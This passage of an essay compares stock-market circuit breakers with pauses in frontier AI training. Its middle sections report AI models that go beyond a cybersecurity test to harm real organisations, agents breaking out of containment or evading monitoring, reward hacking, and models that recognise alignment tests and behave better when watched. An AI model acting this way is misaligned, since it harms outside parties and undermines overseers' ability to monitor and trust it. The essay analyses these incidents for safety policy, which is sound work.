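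Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used a cleverer comparison from the Tokyo exchange, which sets its halt thresholds in yen. A threshold of 30 yen, for example, is 3 percent of the price of a 1,000-yen stock but only 2 percent for a 1,500-yen stock. If both fall 2.5 percent overnight, only the 1,500-yen stock is halted. Since a share's price in yen has little to do with how volatile its morning will be, similar stocks are halted or not almost by chance. Kasahara and Yamada applied this comparison to the 500 most valuable listings from 2014 to 2021, with about 873,000 daily observations and more than 77,000 halts at the morning opening.

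### What traders do while trading is stopped

Shane Corwin and Marc Lipson (2000) studied orders around trading halts in New York and found that traders placed and cancelled many more orders than usual. Corwin and Lipson acknowledged that they had no good comparison case, so their work shows what happens during halts rather than what halts cause.

Many of these orders appear to be serious, based on the Nasdaq data. Traders eventually cancelled about 70 percent of the orders they placed during a halt, compared with more than 80 percent in normal times, and more than half of the orders were still there when trading resumed. Traders might bluff during a halt because they can place orders without risking a trade, but they also have a reason to get an order right, since replacing it means losing its place in the queue.

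Hautsch and Horvath also tested how quickly prices settled. No one trades during a halt, so they worked out the price that the waiting orders would have produced at each moment. Then they found the first price after the halt that held for at least ten minutes without a clear trend, and divided the total move to that stable price by the move so far. A ratio of 1 means that the price has reached the stable price. If a stock had risen 4 percent so far and would settle at a 6 percent gain, the ratio would be 1.5.

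For rising stocks, the ratio fell from 1.74 after 30 seconds of the halt to 1.00 after a minute, and it stayed there. Before the rule existed, the ratio took about four minutes to get as close to 1 after similar rises. For falling stocks, the ratio was never reliably different from 1, with or without a halt. The test excluded 37 of the 195 halts because their prices did not stabilize within an hour.

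Hautsch and Horvath concluded from this evidence that halts improve price discovery. Halted stocks did reach their new price faster when prices were rising, but nobody could trade at that price until the five-minute halt ended, and by then the comparison stocks had reached their new prices too. The halt may have spared some people from trading at bad prices in the meantime, but it did not make the final price more accurate. Halts also did not speed up price discovery when prices were falling, which is when people usually worry about a crash.

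Tokyo's halts, by contrast, delay the start of trading in a stock if the morning's orders would match at a price outside the permitted range. Traders can see this and send new orders, and the exchange widens the range every three minutes until it includes the price. Trading can begin sooner if new orders bring the price back within the range.

On 13 March 2020, orders for Toyota shares would have matched at 5,850 yen at 9:00 a.m., down from the previous close of 6,309. A halt delayed trading until 9:09, when the shares opened at 5,926 yen because new orders had reversed about a sixth of the fall. Across all the morning halts, Kasahara and Yamada found that about 14 percent of the initial price move disappeared before trading began.

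Most of the pressure against the price move came from new limit orders, many at prices good enough to push the market back, while market orders more often went along with the move. This is close to what Greenwald and Stein predicted. Willing buyers existed, and they came forward when they had time to see what was for sale.

At 9:00 the halted stocks' indicated prices were less accurate than those of comparable stocks, perhaps because traders expected a delay and held back their orders. By the time trading began, Kasahara and Yamada detected no difference in accuracy. Traders in both markets learned new information during the halt, but neither study shows that they learned more than they would have by trading.

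Laboratory markets allow a more direct test because the experimenter knows the asset's true value. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, ran nine markets under three rules: no interruption, a temporary halt, or closure for the rest of the trading period. The rules made no difference to how far prices strayed from true value, which depended instead on how unevenly information was spread among the traders. Nine small markets are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result agrees with the field evidence.

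### Volatility and trading costs afterwards

The older studies found that markets were more volatile after a halt. Lee and colleagues found that on the first full trading day after a halt, trading volume was 230 percent higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. Volume was still elevated on the third day, but the extra volatility faded within hours. Press coverage explained part of both increases, which suggests that news caused some of what looks like an effect of the halt.

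Studies in other markets mostly agree. *The Efficiency of Trading Halts* (Bacha, Rashid and Ramlee, 2008) reports that trading volume and volatility rose after halts in Malaysia between 2000 and 2004. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found that trading on the Spanish exchange took about 90 minutes to return to normal after automatic halts. They had no suitable comparison, so they drew no conclusion about the cause.

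Hautsch and Horvath found a similar result for Nasdaq. Volatility was about twice as high after a halt as in the matched cases, and stayed high for around 30 minutes. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers accept, was about 20 percent wider for the next hour, which made trading more expensive. The published version of the study, *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath 2019), again concluded that halts do not "cool off" markets.

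Kasahara and Yamada found the opposite in Tokyo, where a halt at the opening cut volatility over the next half hour by about 31 percent. The effect was weaker but still visible in a window that began 90 minutes after trading started. The bid-ask spread was narrower by about 7.6 basis points, or 0.076 percent of the price.

Kasahara and Yamada's paper also shows how much the result depends on the comparison. When they compared halted stocks with the rest, adjusting for the usual measurable differences, halts seemed to increase volatility. Halts seemed to reduce it only when they used the arbitrary yen thresholds. Weaker comparisons could easily have made halts look responsible for turmoil that was already there, and this may be true of some of the older American work.

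The Nasdaq result could still be right, though, because the two studies measure different things. Kasahara and Yamada estimate the effect of one more halt in a market where everyone already knows the rule. Hautsch and Horvath's estimate also includes the effects of the rule itself, such as any change in how traders behave when they expect a halt. A halt could calm a stock once it begins, even if the rule unsettles trading beforehand.

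The halts also differ. Tokyo's thresholds lie only 1.5 to 3 percent from the reference price, so the study covers many mild disturbances in large companies, while Nasdaq's halts required a much larger shock. Most importantly, Tokyo's morning halts extend an opening auction whose orders are out of balance, rather than interrupting trading that has already begun. The Tokyo result is therefore good evidence for giving an auction more time, but weaker evidence for stopping a market in the middle of the day.

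### Halts during a general fall

Market-wide circuit breakers are harder to study. The US version had halted trading on only five days by the end of March 2020, and because it halts every stock at once, researchers have no stocks still trading to use as a comparison.

According to Ackert's review, Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that in the first of these episodes, in 1997, traders cut back their orders during the halt. Greenwald and Stein would have hoped for traders to add orders. Goldstein and Kavajecz concluded that in a falling market, a closed exchange creates more uncertainty than an open one.

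The evidence on the four halts of March 2020 is more favourable. On average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative once trading resumed, according to a World Federation of Exchanges study reported by Markets Media. The federation represents exchanges, which operate these halts and have an interest in defending them. The federation also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks, according to the Jamaica Observer's *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers effective as tools*.

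Tokyo's single-stock halts have the same weakness. They did less to reduce volatility after overnight falls than after rises, and less when the whole market had moved a lot or the stock had been very volatile the day before. Kasahara and Yamada suggest that traders fear "catching a falling knife", or buying a stock that keeps dropping.

A halt cannot make anyone want to buy. When one company's shares fall for no good reason, other investors have the money and confidence to buy them. In a general panic they may lack both, and seeing how far sell orders outnumber buy orders might even frighten them. Halts therefore seem to work better on small or single-stock disturbances than on the kind of crash that led to their invention.

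### How much depends on the reopening

William Christie, Shane Corwin and Jeffrey Harris (2002) made the most direct comparison of reopening procedures, using Nasdaq halts for news. Dealers had five minutes to post prices before a same-day reopening and 90 minutes before a next-morning one. Volatility and spreads jumped after the five-minute procedure. After the 90-minute one, volatility rose much less and spreads were close to normal. Traders learned more before a next-morning reopening, though some of the benefit may have come from having a night to read the news rather than from the longer quotation period.

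During the crash of October 1987, the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange disclosed the order imbalance for an hour before its auction. Beni Lauterbach and Uri Ben-Zion, in *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993), found that circuit breakers reduced the next day's opening imbalance and the initial loss. They did not change where prices ended up, which is the right outcome if the fall reflected what investors really thought.

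Price limits also restrict trading, but without collecting all the orders into an auction. Spain had both halts and price limits at the same time, and *Relative Performance of Trading Halts and Price Limits*, by Kim, Yagüe and Yang, reported that volatility there stayed the same after halts but rose after a price hit its limit. Spreads narrowed after halts and widened after limit hits. Different events may trigger halts and limit hits, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

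Kenneth Kim and Ghon Rhee (1997) found a similar weakness in Tokyo's daily price limits, which are separate from its opening halts. They compared stocks that hit the limit with stocks that came close to it, and found that the limits pushed volatility into the following days. But Saikat Deb and colleagues (2017) found that limits on the same exchange curbed short-lived volatility.

Volatility can be higher after a halt even when trading resumes through a good auction. It was higher after both the New York halts that Lee and colleagues studied and the Nasdaq halts in Hautsch and Horvath's sample, which normally ended in auctions. The fixed length of Nasdaq's halts may be part of the reason. Hautsch and Horvath found that prices settled early in the five minutes and suggested that exchanges could shorten the halts without losing much. Tokyo's procedure instead ends as soon as the orders produce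 an acceptable price, and takes longer when the imbalance is large.

### The effects with good support

The best-supported finding is that traders use a halt to revise their orders, and that a price close to the later one often emerges before trading resumes. This holds in New York, on Nasdaq and in Tokyo, and Greenwald and Stein's account explains it well. Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that halts make prices more accurate, and there is no good evidence that they change where prices settle in the long run.

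Whether halts raise or lower volatility is unsettled. Most American studies found an increase that faded within hours. The study with the most convincing comparison found a decrease, but under an unusually favourable procedure. A halt can probably calm a market for an hour or two if the disturbance is modest, traders can see each other's orders, and trading resumes through a long enough auction.

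The first premise of the case for training pauses, that knowledge catches up during a stop, is therefore partly true of markets. But traders catch up within minutes because thousands of them send orders to one place, where a known procedure turns them into a price. During a training pause, assessors have to find things out for themselves.

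## What safety assessors can learn during a short pause

A training pause mainly gives safety assessors more time to work before the developer takes its next risky step. An eleven-day pause gives them eleven extra days at most, and fewer if they spend the first week waiting for access to a model or for a secure place to run it.

Traders in a halt can catch up within minutes by pooling what they already know. Some safety knowledge is scattered in the same way, for instance in logs that nobody has read. Much of the rest does not exist until somebody produces it by research, and when training restarts, no reopening price shows whether anybody did. For information catch-up to work in AI, four things have to be true:

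1. Time can answer some of the open safety questions.
2. The pause is long enough to answer them.
3. Assessors have the access and independence to do so.
4. The answers can change the decision to resume.

### Whether time helps without new models

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception. He wrote that studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and they spent that time on alignment.

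The summer's incidents support his view that there is something to learn. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model through simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers, who studied only existing models, found that those from other developers behaved similarly.

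An opponent of pausing argued in the 2023 debate that alignment research would stall without new models, because researchers make progress by trying a method on a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause, the opponent argued, they would have only models they could already control fairly well, and untested guesses would become accepted views. The opponent's historical example was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers were said to have had no general-purpose system to experiment on and to have produced much theory that proved of little use. The opponent also argued that alignment and capability work are hard to separate, so stopping one may stop the other.

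Amodei and this opponent agree that researchers need capable models to study, and that they could learn little about the dangers of later models from those of 2023. The argument that a pause stalls research is a strong objection to a stop of several years, but people will not run out of things to learn from Mythos 5 and its successors in six weeks.

The objection also depends on which stage of training is paused. It barely applies to Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, because that begins just when assessors have a new and more capable model to examine. If a developer postpones pretraining, assessors have only the models they already had, and they still don't know how the next one will behave.

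When OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run, it first trained and tested at a smaller scale. This works only if results from small runs predict those of large ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, acknowledges that new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, raises a more basic doubt in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks of later systems acceptable. If making those risks acceptable requires a discovery that nobody has made, assessors who spend a few weeks working carefully will answer the wrong questions.

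### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI spent its summer pauses mostly on engineering. It put stronger barriers around any work that runs model-written code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing access rights. Its monitoring had focused on the work it thought riskiest and left out some runs in which models used tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. The extra monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

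OpenAI also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, and improved the reward models that are supposed to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Because safety research restarted first, assessors could resume work before other researchers.

During the eleven days in September, OpenAI tightened its defences and then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, Reuters reported. One was in outside software that many other companies use. These discoveries are the clearest case of information catch-up in any of the 2026 pauses. They revealed weaknesses in the model's containment, but not how the next model would behave if it found another way out.

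Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). By the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, it had built a system that scans a model's actions as it works. If the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

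Both companies blamed their reinforcement learning environments for part of the trouble. A model trained on rewards can learn to get them by cheating or doing damage, which is called reward hacking. A developer can repair a faulty task in an afternoon, but finding out whether a model has already learned a general habit from such tasks takes much longer.

Anthropic's current delay is meant to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Rojas reported that more than 100 technical employees have moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to other projects, including alignment.

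A hundred people working for six weeks put in 600 person-weeks, or about eleven and a half years of work for one person. The transfer is therefore a larger commitment than its length suggests, but this overstates the useful work, because people new to alignment need time to become productive and some experiments take just as long with more staff. If the hundred keep working on alignment after January, the transfer may well do more for safety than the delay.

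### How long the work takes

Several safety tasks from 2026 have dates attached, so it is possible to see which ones fit into a short pause.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. UK AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August. Eleven weeks later, on 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic both published their explanations of the model's behaviour.

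UK AISI had also paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing in the week of 1 October, after a first phase of repairs. OpenAI's September pause ended that same week, so one of the main outside testers could not run its riskiest tests while OpenAI's training was stopped.

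| Task | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a training environment | OpenAI, after 20 September | 11 days |
| Repairing a testing environment | UK AISI, from its August incident report | About 8 weeks for the first phase |
| Securing model weights | Anthropic, which began moving engineers to security in April and wanted more time in November | At least 7 months |
| Running a battery of dangerous-capability tests | An estimate, assuming that a secure environment is ready | Days to a few weeks |
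| Searching old records for incidents | Anthropic, from its first results to its wider search | About 6 weeks |
| An outside investigation | METR, on the Hugging Face breach | About 5 weeks |
| Explaining one incident | UK AISI and Anthropic, on Mythos 5 | About 11 weeks |
| Solving an alignment problem | None finished; Amodei hopes for an extra year or two | Unknown |

These times include writing and review, and a team in a hurry might go faster. But a rushed search can miss incidents, as Anthropic found when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote), and on 30 July it reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August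 while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. The evidence was already in Anthropic's files, so this was as close as safety work gets to pooling existing information, and it still took six weeks. A developer that restarted training after the first search would have had an incomplete list of incidents. In this case the missing incident resembled the other three, so a complete list might not have changed the decision to restart.

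Critics who want AI development to stop think that all these periods are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI:

extra time = generations × wait per generation = 6 × 14 days = 84 days

Häggström calls six generations an optimistic guess. Over six generations, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would total 360 to 540 days. That is close to the low end of the year or two he hopes for, so by his own standard the longer waits are about right and the 14-day wait is much too short. These totals assume that developers don't make up the time elsewhere.

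Some of the work people want done would take longer than any single pause. A comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on Mowshowitz's blog, lists much better interpretability (the ability to see what happens inside a model), well-funded and experienced independent auditors, and a large effort to automate alignment research. This work could start during a six-week pause, but a slower pace over several years would suit it better than a stop.

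Automation may shorten some of the work. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the company's defences within the eleven-day pause, and Claude reviewed millions of transcripts, more than people could have read in the time. If agents could speed up alignment research as much, assessors could do far more of it in two weeks than they can now.

In both cases, though, staff could tell the agents what to look for. Assessors often don't know what form a hidden fault would take. Automation will therefore probably help more with problems researchers have already defined than with those they have only begun to suspect.

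When OpenAI stopped running its most capable models with tools in September, it gave up some of the labour that could have gone into safety work. Anthropic's waiting period avoids this by letting a new model work on alignment during the two weeks when it may not work on capabilities.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in October that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An outside review can find weaknesses that a developer has missed, but it gives less assurance if the reviewers can't return to check the fixes.

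Embedded evaluators are meant to close that gap. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. In Amodei's September proposal, they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

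OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters a good deal in a short pause, because a report that comes out after training has resumed can't influence the decision to resume.

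OpenAI's two-week and eleven-day pauses both ended before the arrangements for embedding outside evaluators began. Anthropic's current delay is the first pause this year with embedded evaluators already working inside the company, so it is the first in which outsiders can watch how the company uses the time.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners answer to a regulator that can restrict what the bank does, whereas METR's staff can only report what they find. There are only six of them, in a company that had 481 million transcripts to search after one set of incidents. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access is not enough. Barbara Ortutay reported for the Associated Press that his outline for a law includes "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they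 license.

### Models that suspect a test

Even with full access to a model, assessors may not learn how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest Mythos model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

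A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic examines the model's internal activity to try to score whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one automated audit, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

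UK AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Some invented numbers show what this does to a pause. Suppose assessors think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and they have a test that exposes the fault half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 5 percent:

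chance of a fault after a pass = (0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053

Suppose instead that the model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so the fault shows up only one time in ten. The chance of a fault after a pass is then about 9 percent, hardly lower than before the test. Repeating the test for another month would add little, because the model would probably recognise it again. Assessors would need a more convincing test or a reliable way to read the model's internal activity, and nobody knows how long the research for either would take.

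Bad evaluation results are more reliable evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Assessors can therefore find a reason to extend the pause within a few days, but they may need months to find a good reason to restart.

Newer models may be even harder to assess. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's tests of several properties that help people catch a misbehaving model. Many of these properties have weakened since May, some faster than the team expected. This strengthens Amodei's case for buying time, since assessors may learn more from today's models than from the next ones. It also weakens the argument that research needs ever newer models, because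 researchers learn less from a more capable model if they can't trust what they observe.

### Whether the answers can keep training stopped

In June 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic published a report that discussed a worldwide pause. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, asked what such a pause would be for and wrote that a pause without an exit condition is "merely a deferral". Hahn pointed out that the company had not said what alignment research must achieve before work resumes, how well people must understand the inside of a model, or who would verify it. Anthropic had acknowledged in its report that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

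A developer that fixes a leaking environment during a pause is safer afterwards, even if it never wrote down an exit condition. But a pause to let assessors catch up on information is useful only if some finding could keep training stopped. Otherwise, nothing they learn can affect the decision to resume, and they might as well have studied the model while training continued.

UK AISI gave a good example of an exit condition when it stopped its own tests. Its August incident report named three changes it would make before resuming the riskiest ones: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. In October it reported that it had made the changes and described the work still to do, so anybody could compare the result with what it had promised.

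Those conditions were easy to state because they describe work to be done. Nobody can yet write an equally clear condition for alignment. "The model will not deceive its operators" describes the right result, but models now recognise the tests that would confirm it. A developer can either set a condition it knows how to meet, which may have little to do with the danger, or set the condition it cares about and perhaps never resume training.

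Assessors might use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. For a training run, a developer might claim that the model cannot cause serious harm before someone stops it. The developer would support this with smaller claims about the barriers around the model, the monitoring and the model's own behaviour, and give evidence for each. Reviewers could then challenge the weakest part. If the evidence about behaviour is poor, the developer has to show that the barriers would hold even if the model were trying to escape.

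In a post on 28 September, during its pause in training, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, a goal to work towards. OpenAI resumed training three days after the post.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, had made a similar demand after the summer pauses. He called them "a good first step" but wanted pacing that is predictable and verifiable, according to Nolan. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

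OpenAI restricted Astra in 2026 in response to findings, but the company was judging its own evidence. Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test of whether assessors can influence a restart, because METR's staff will be on site. Even if they report that the alignment work has fallen short, Anthropic could still begin pretraining the next day.

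## The magnet effect: rushing before an expected stop

Traders who see a halt coming can trade before it begins, and if enough of them do, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models this effect for traders who have to trade for their own reasons, such as raising cash. They would spread their orders over time if there were no circuit breaker, but with one in place they trade early when the price nears the threshold, because they might not get another chance. This makes prices swing more and a halt more likely.

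If developers behave the same way, the second premise of the case for training pauses is false. A developer might skip safety checks to get ahead of a pause meant to allow more of them.

### When it pays to sell early

A trader who would prefer to sell later should sell now if

chance of a halt × cost of being stuck > cost of selling now

The cost of being stuck is whatever the trader loses because the market is closed, for example when a lender demands repayment during the halt. The cost of selling now is how much selling in a hurry lowers the price the trader gets.

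Suppose a fund wants to sell $1 million of shares by the end of the day. Rushing the sale would cost it $5,000, and a halt would cost it $40,000. It should rush if the chance of a halt is above 12.5 percent, because 5,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.125. The fund waits in the morning, when the chance is 2 percent, but sells after an hour of falling prices raises it to 20 percent.

That sale pushes the price nearer to the threshold and raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 such funds face costs of being stuck that are spread evenly between zero and $80,000. Suppose also that the chance of a halt rises linearly with the number of funds that rush, from 10 percent if none do to 50 percent if they all do.

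| Chance of a halt that the funds expect | Funds sell if being stuck would cost more than | Funds that sell | New chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | 375 | 25% |
| 25% | $20,000 | 750 | 40% |
| 40% | $12,500 | 844 | 44% |
| 44% | $11,300 | 859 | 44% |

The rush stops growing when the chance of a halt reaches 44 percent, more than four times the original chance. If the chance had started at 6 percent, even the fund with the most to lose would have waited, and the chance would have stayed at 6 percent. But a rush could still have started if all the funds had expected the others to sell. In that case, 843 of them would have sold, raising the chance to about 40 percent and justifying their worry.

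This resembles a bank run. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) point out in *Circuit breakers and market runs* that similar runs can happen in share markets. Investors may therefore rush to sell because they expect others to sell first, even when no halt is expected. Regulators use circuit breakers to contain these runs, but a halt can interrupt one kind of rush while causing another.

The inequality implies that the effect should be strongest where halts are long, traders have no other way out, and ordinary price swings often bring the market close to the threshold.

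### What happens to investors with debts

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found a magnet effect with a different mechanism in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). An early draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describes it. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If optimists own 80 percent of the wealth and value a share at $100, and pessimists value it at $90, the price is $98.

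The optimists can carry debt because they can sell shares if bad news comes. They can't sell once the market closes, so they have to pay off their debts before then. Only the pessimists are left to set the price, and it falls to $90. The fall is larger when there are fewer pessimists, because the price started further above their valuation. If the two groups were equally rich, the price would fall from $95 to $90.

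The draft also defines the magnet effect precisely, as the difference that a circuit breaker makes to the chance of the price reaching the threshold within a given time. This difference is negligible when the price is far from the threshold, grows as the price gets closer, and disappears at the threshold, where the chance is 100 percent either way. Anyone who chooses a threshold using prices from before the circuit breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will halt trading, because traders at the time had no halt to anticipate.

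The researchers tested their model on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. MIT Sloan reported that as the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a market near the threshold has already fallen a long way, and such markets tend to be volatile anyway. The time of day could help separate the two explanations, because the 7 and 13 percent thresholds lapse at 3:25 p.m. At 3:20, a market that is down 6 percent is one percentage point from a halt, but at 3:30 it is fourteen points away.

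A circuit breaker may be worth having even if it creates a magnet effect. In the 2024 paper, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall. It is more harmful if they trade mainly to share risk and more helpful if they trade mainly on irrational speculation.

### Divided evidence from single stocks

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, listed 33 studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Closing prices reveal little about what traders did in the minutes before a halt, but results also conflict among the studies that used prices from within the day. There were 21 such studies, and seven of them found no effect. Sifat and Mohamad's main criticism of the methods is that most of the studies could not show what would have happened without the rule.

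Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) were the first to find the effect in real prices, in *The magnet effect of price limits*. They used intraday prices from the Taiwan exchange, which had daily price limits in both directions. Prices clearly sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. The result held after they allowed for momentum, the tendency of a moving price to keep going, and also held in data from another period.

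Fear of getting stuck in a falling stock doesn't explain why the effect is stronger at the upper limit. Buyers may fear missing a rise, or speculators may be pushing the price to the limit deliberately. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes a popular strategy in China in which speculators push a stock up to its limit and sell it at a profit the next day.

*An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, by Du, Liu and Rhee, examines orders as well as prices for Korean stocks. When a stock was about to hit its price limit, investors placed more orders, used a larger share of market orders, and often changed existing orders so that they would execute sooner. These changes were faster where the price limits were narrower, as one would expect from the inequality.

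Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found the opposite in Spain. Prices hit their limits surprisingly rarely, even when they were already very close. They either reversed or slowed down as they approached, and the most aggressive traders became more patient. This is probably because hitting a limit started a five-minute auction instead of shutting traders out, so traders who could still sell minutes later had little reason to rush.

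*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 similar short interruptions on two large European exchanges. Sifat and Mohamad list it among the studies that found no magnet effect, but they list Hautsch and Horvath's study of Nasdaq among those that found one, even though Nasdaq's halts also lasted only five minutes. A short halt probably weakens the magnet effect but doesn't always remove it.

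Some studies found that prices moved away from a limit. Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook studied US Treasury bond futures on mornings after a large overnight move. The closer the price was to its limit, the more it tended to reverse, but the effect was mild. Evidence for a magnet effect is generally weaker in futures than in shares, perhaps because a trader locked out of one futures contract can often use a similar one.

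The laboratory markets run by Ackert and colleagues give the clearest evidence that people rush. Traders who faced a forced closure traded earlier, although this did not make prices less accurate.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45 percent in three months the previous summer. A 5 percent move in the index in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day.

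On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the fall had reached 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January the index crossed the first threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from the next morning.

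The two thresholds worked badly together. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so both the chance of a second halt and the cost of being stuck were high. The MWCB Working Group noted that the US thresholds of 1997 had the same fault.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, uses second-by-second records of Chinese index futures to examine how traders behaved near the thresholds. As the index approached a threshold, the next price move was no more likely to be downward than before, and ordinary volatility did not change. But sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of orders for them to trade against did not grow.

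For comparison, the researchers examined a period before the rule that also included a move large enough to have triggered it. Being near the 5 or 7 percent mark made no difference to jumps in that period. This supports the view that the rule caused some of the trouble, but the sample contains only two days when trading stopped. Sifat and Mohamad list two other studies of the Chinese rule, only one of which found a magnet effect.

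### The four US halts of March 2020

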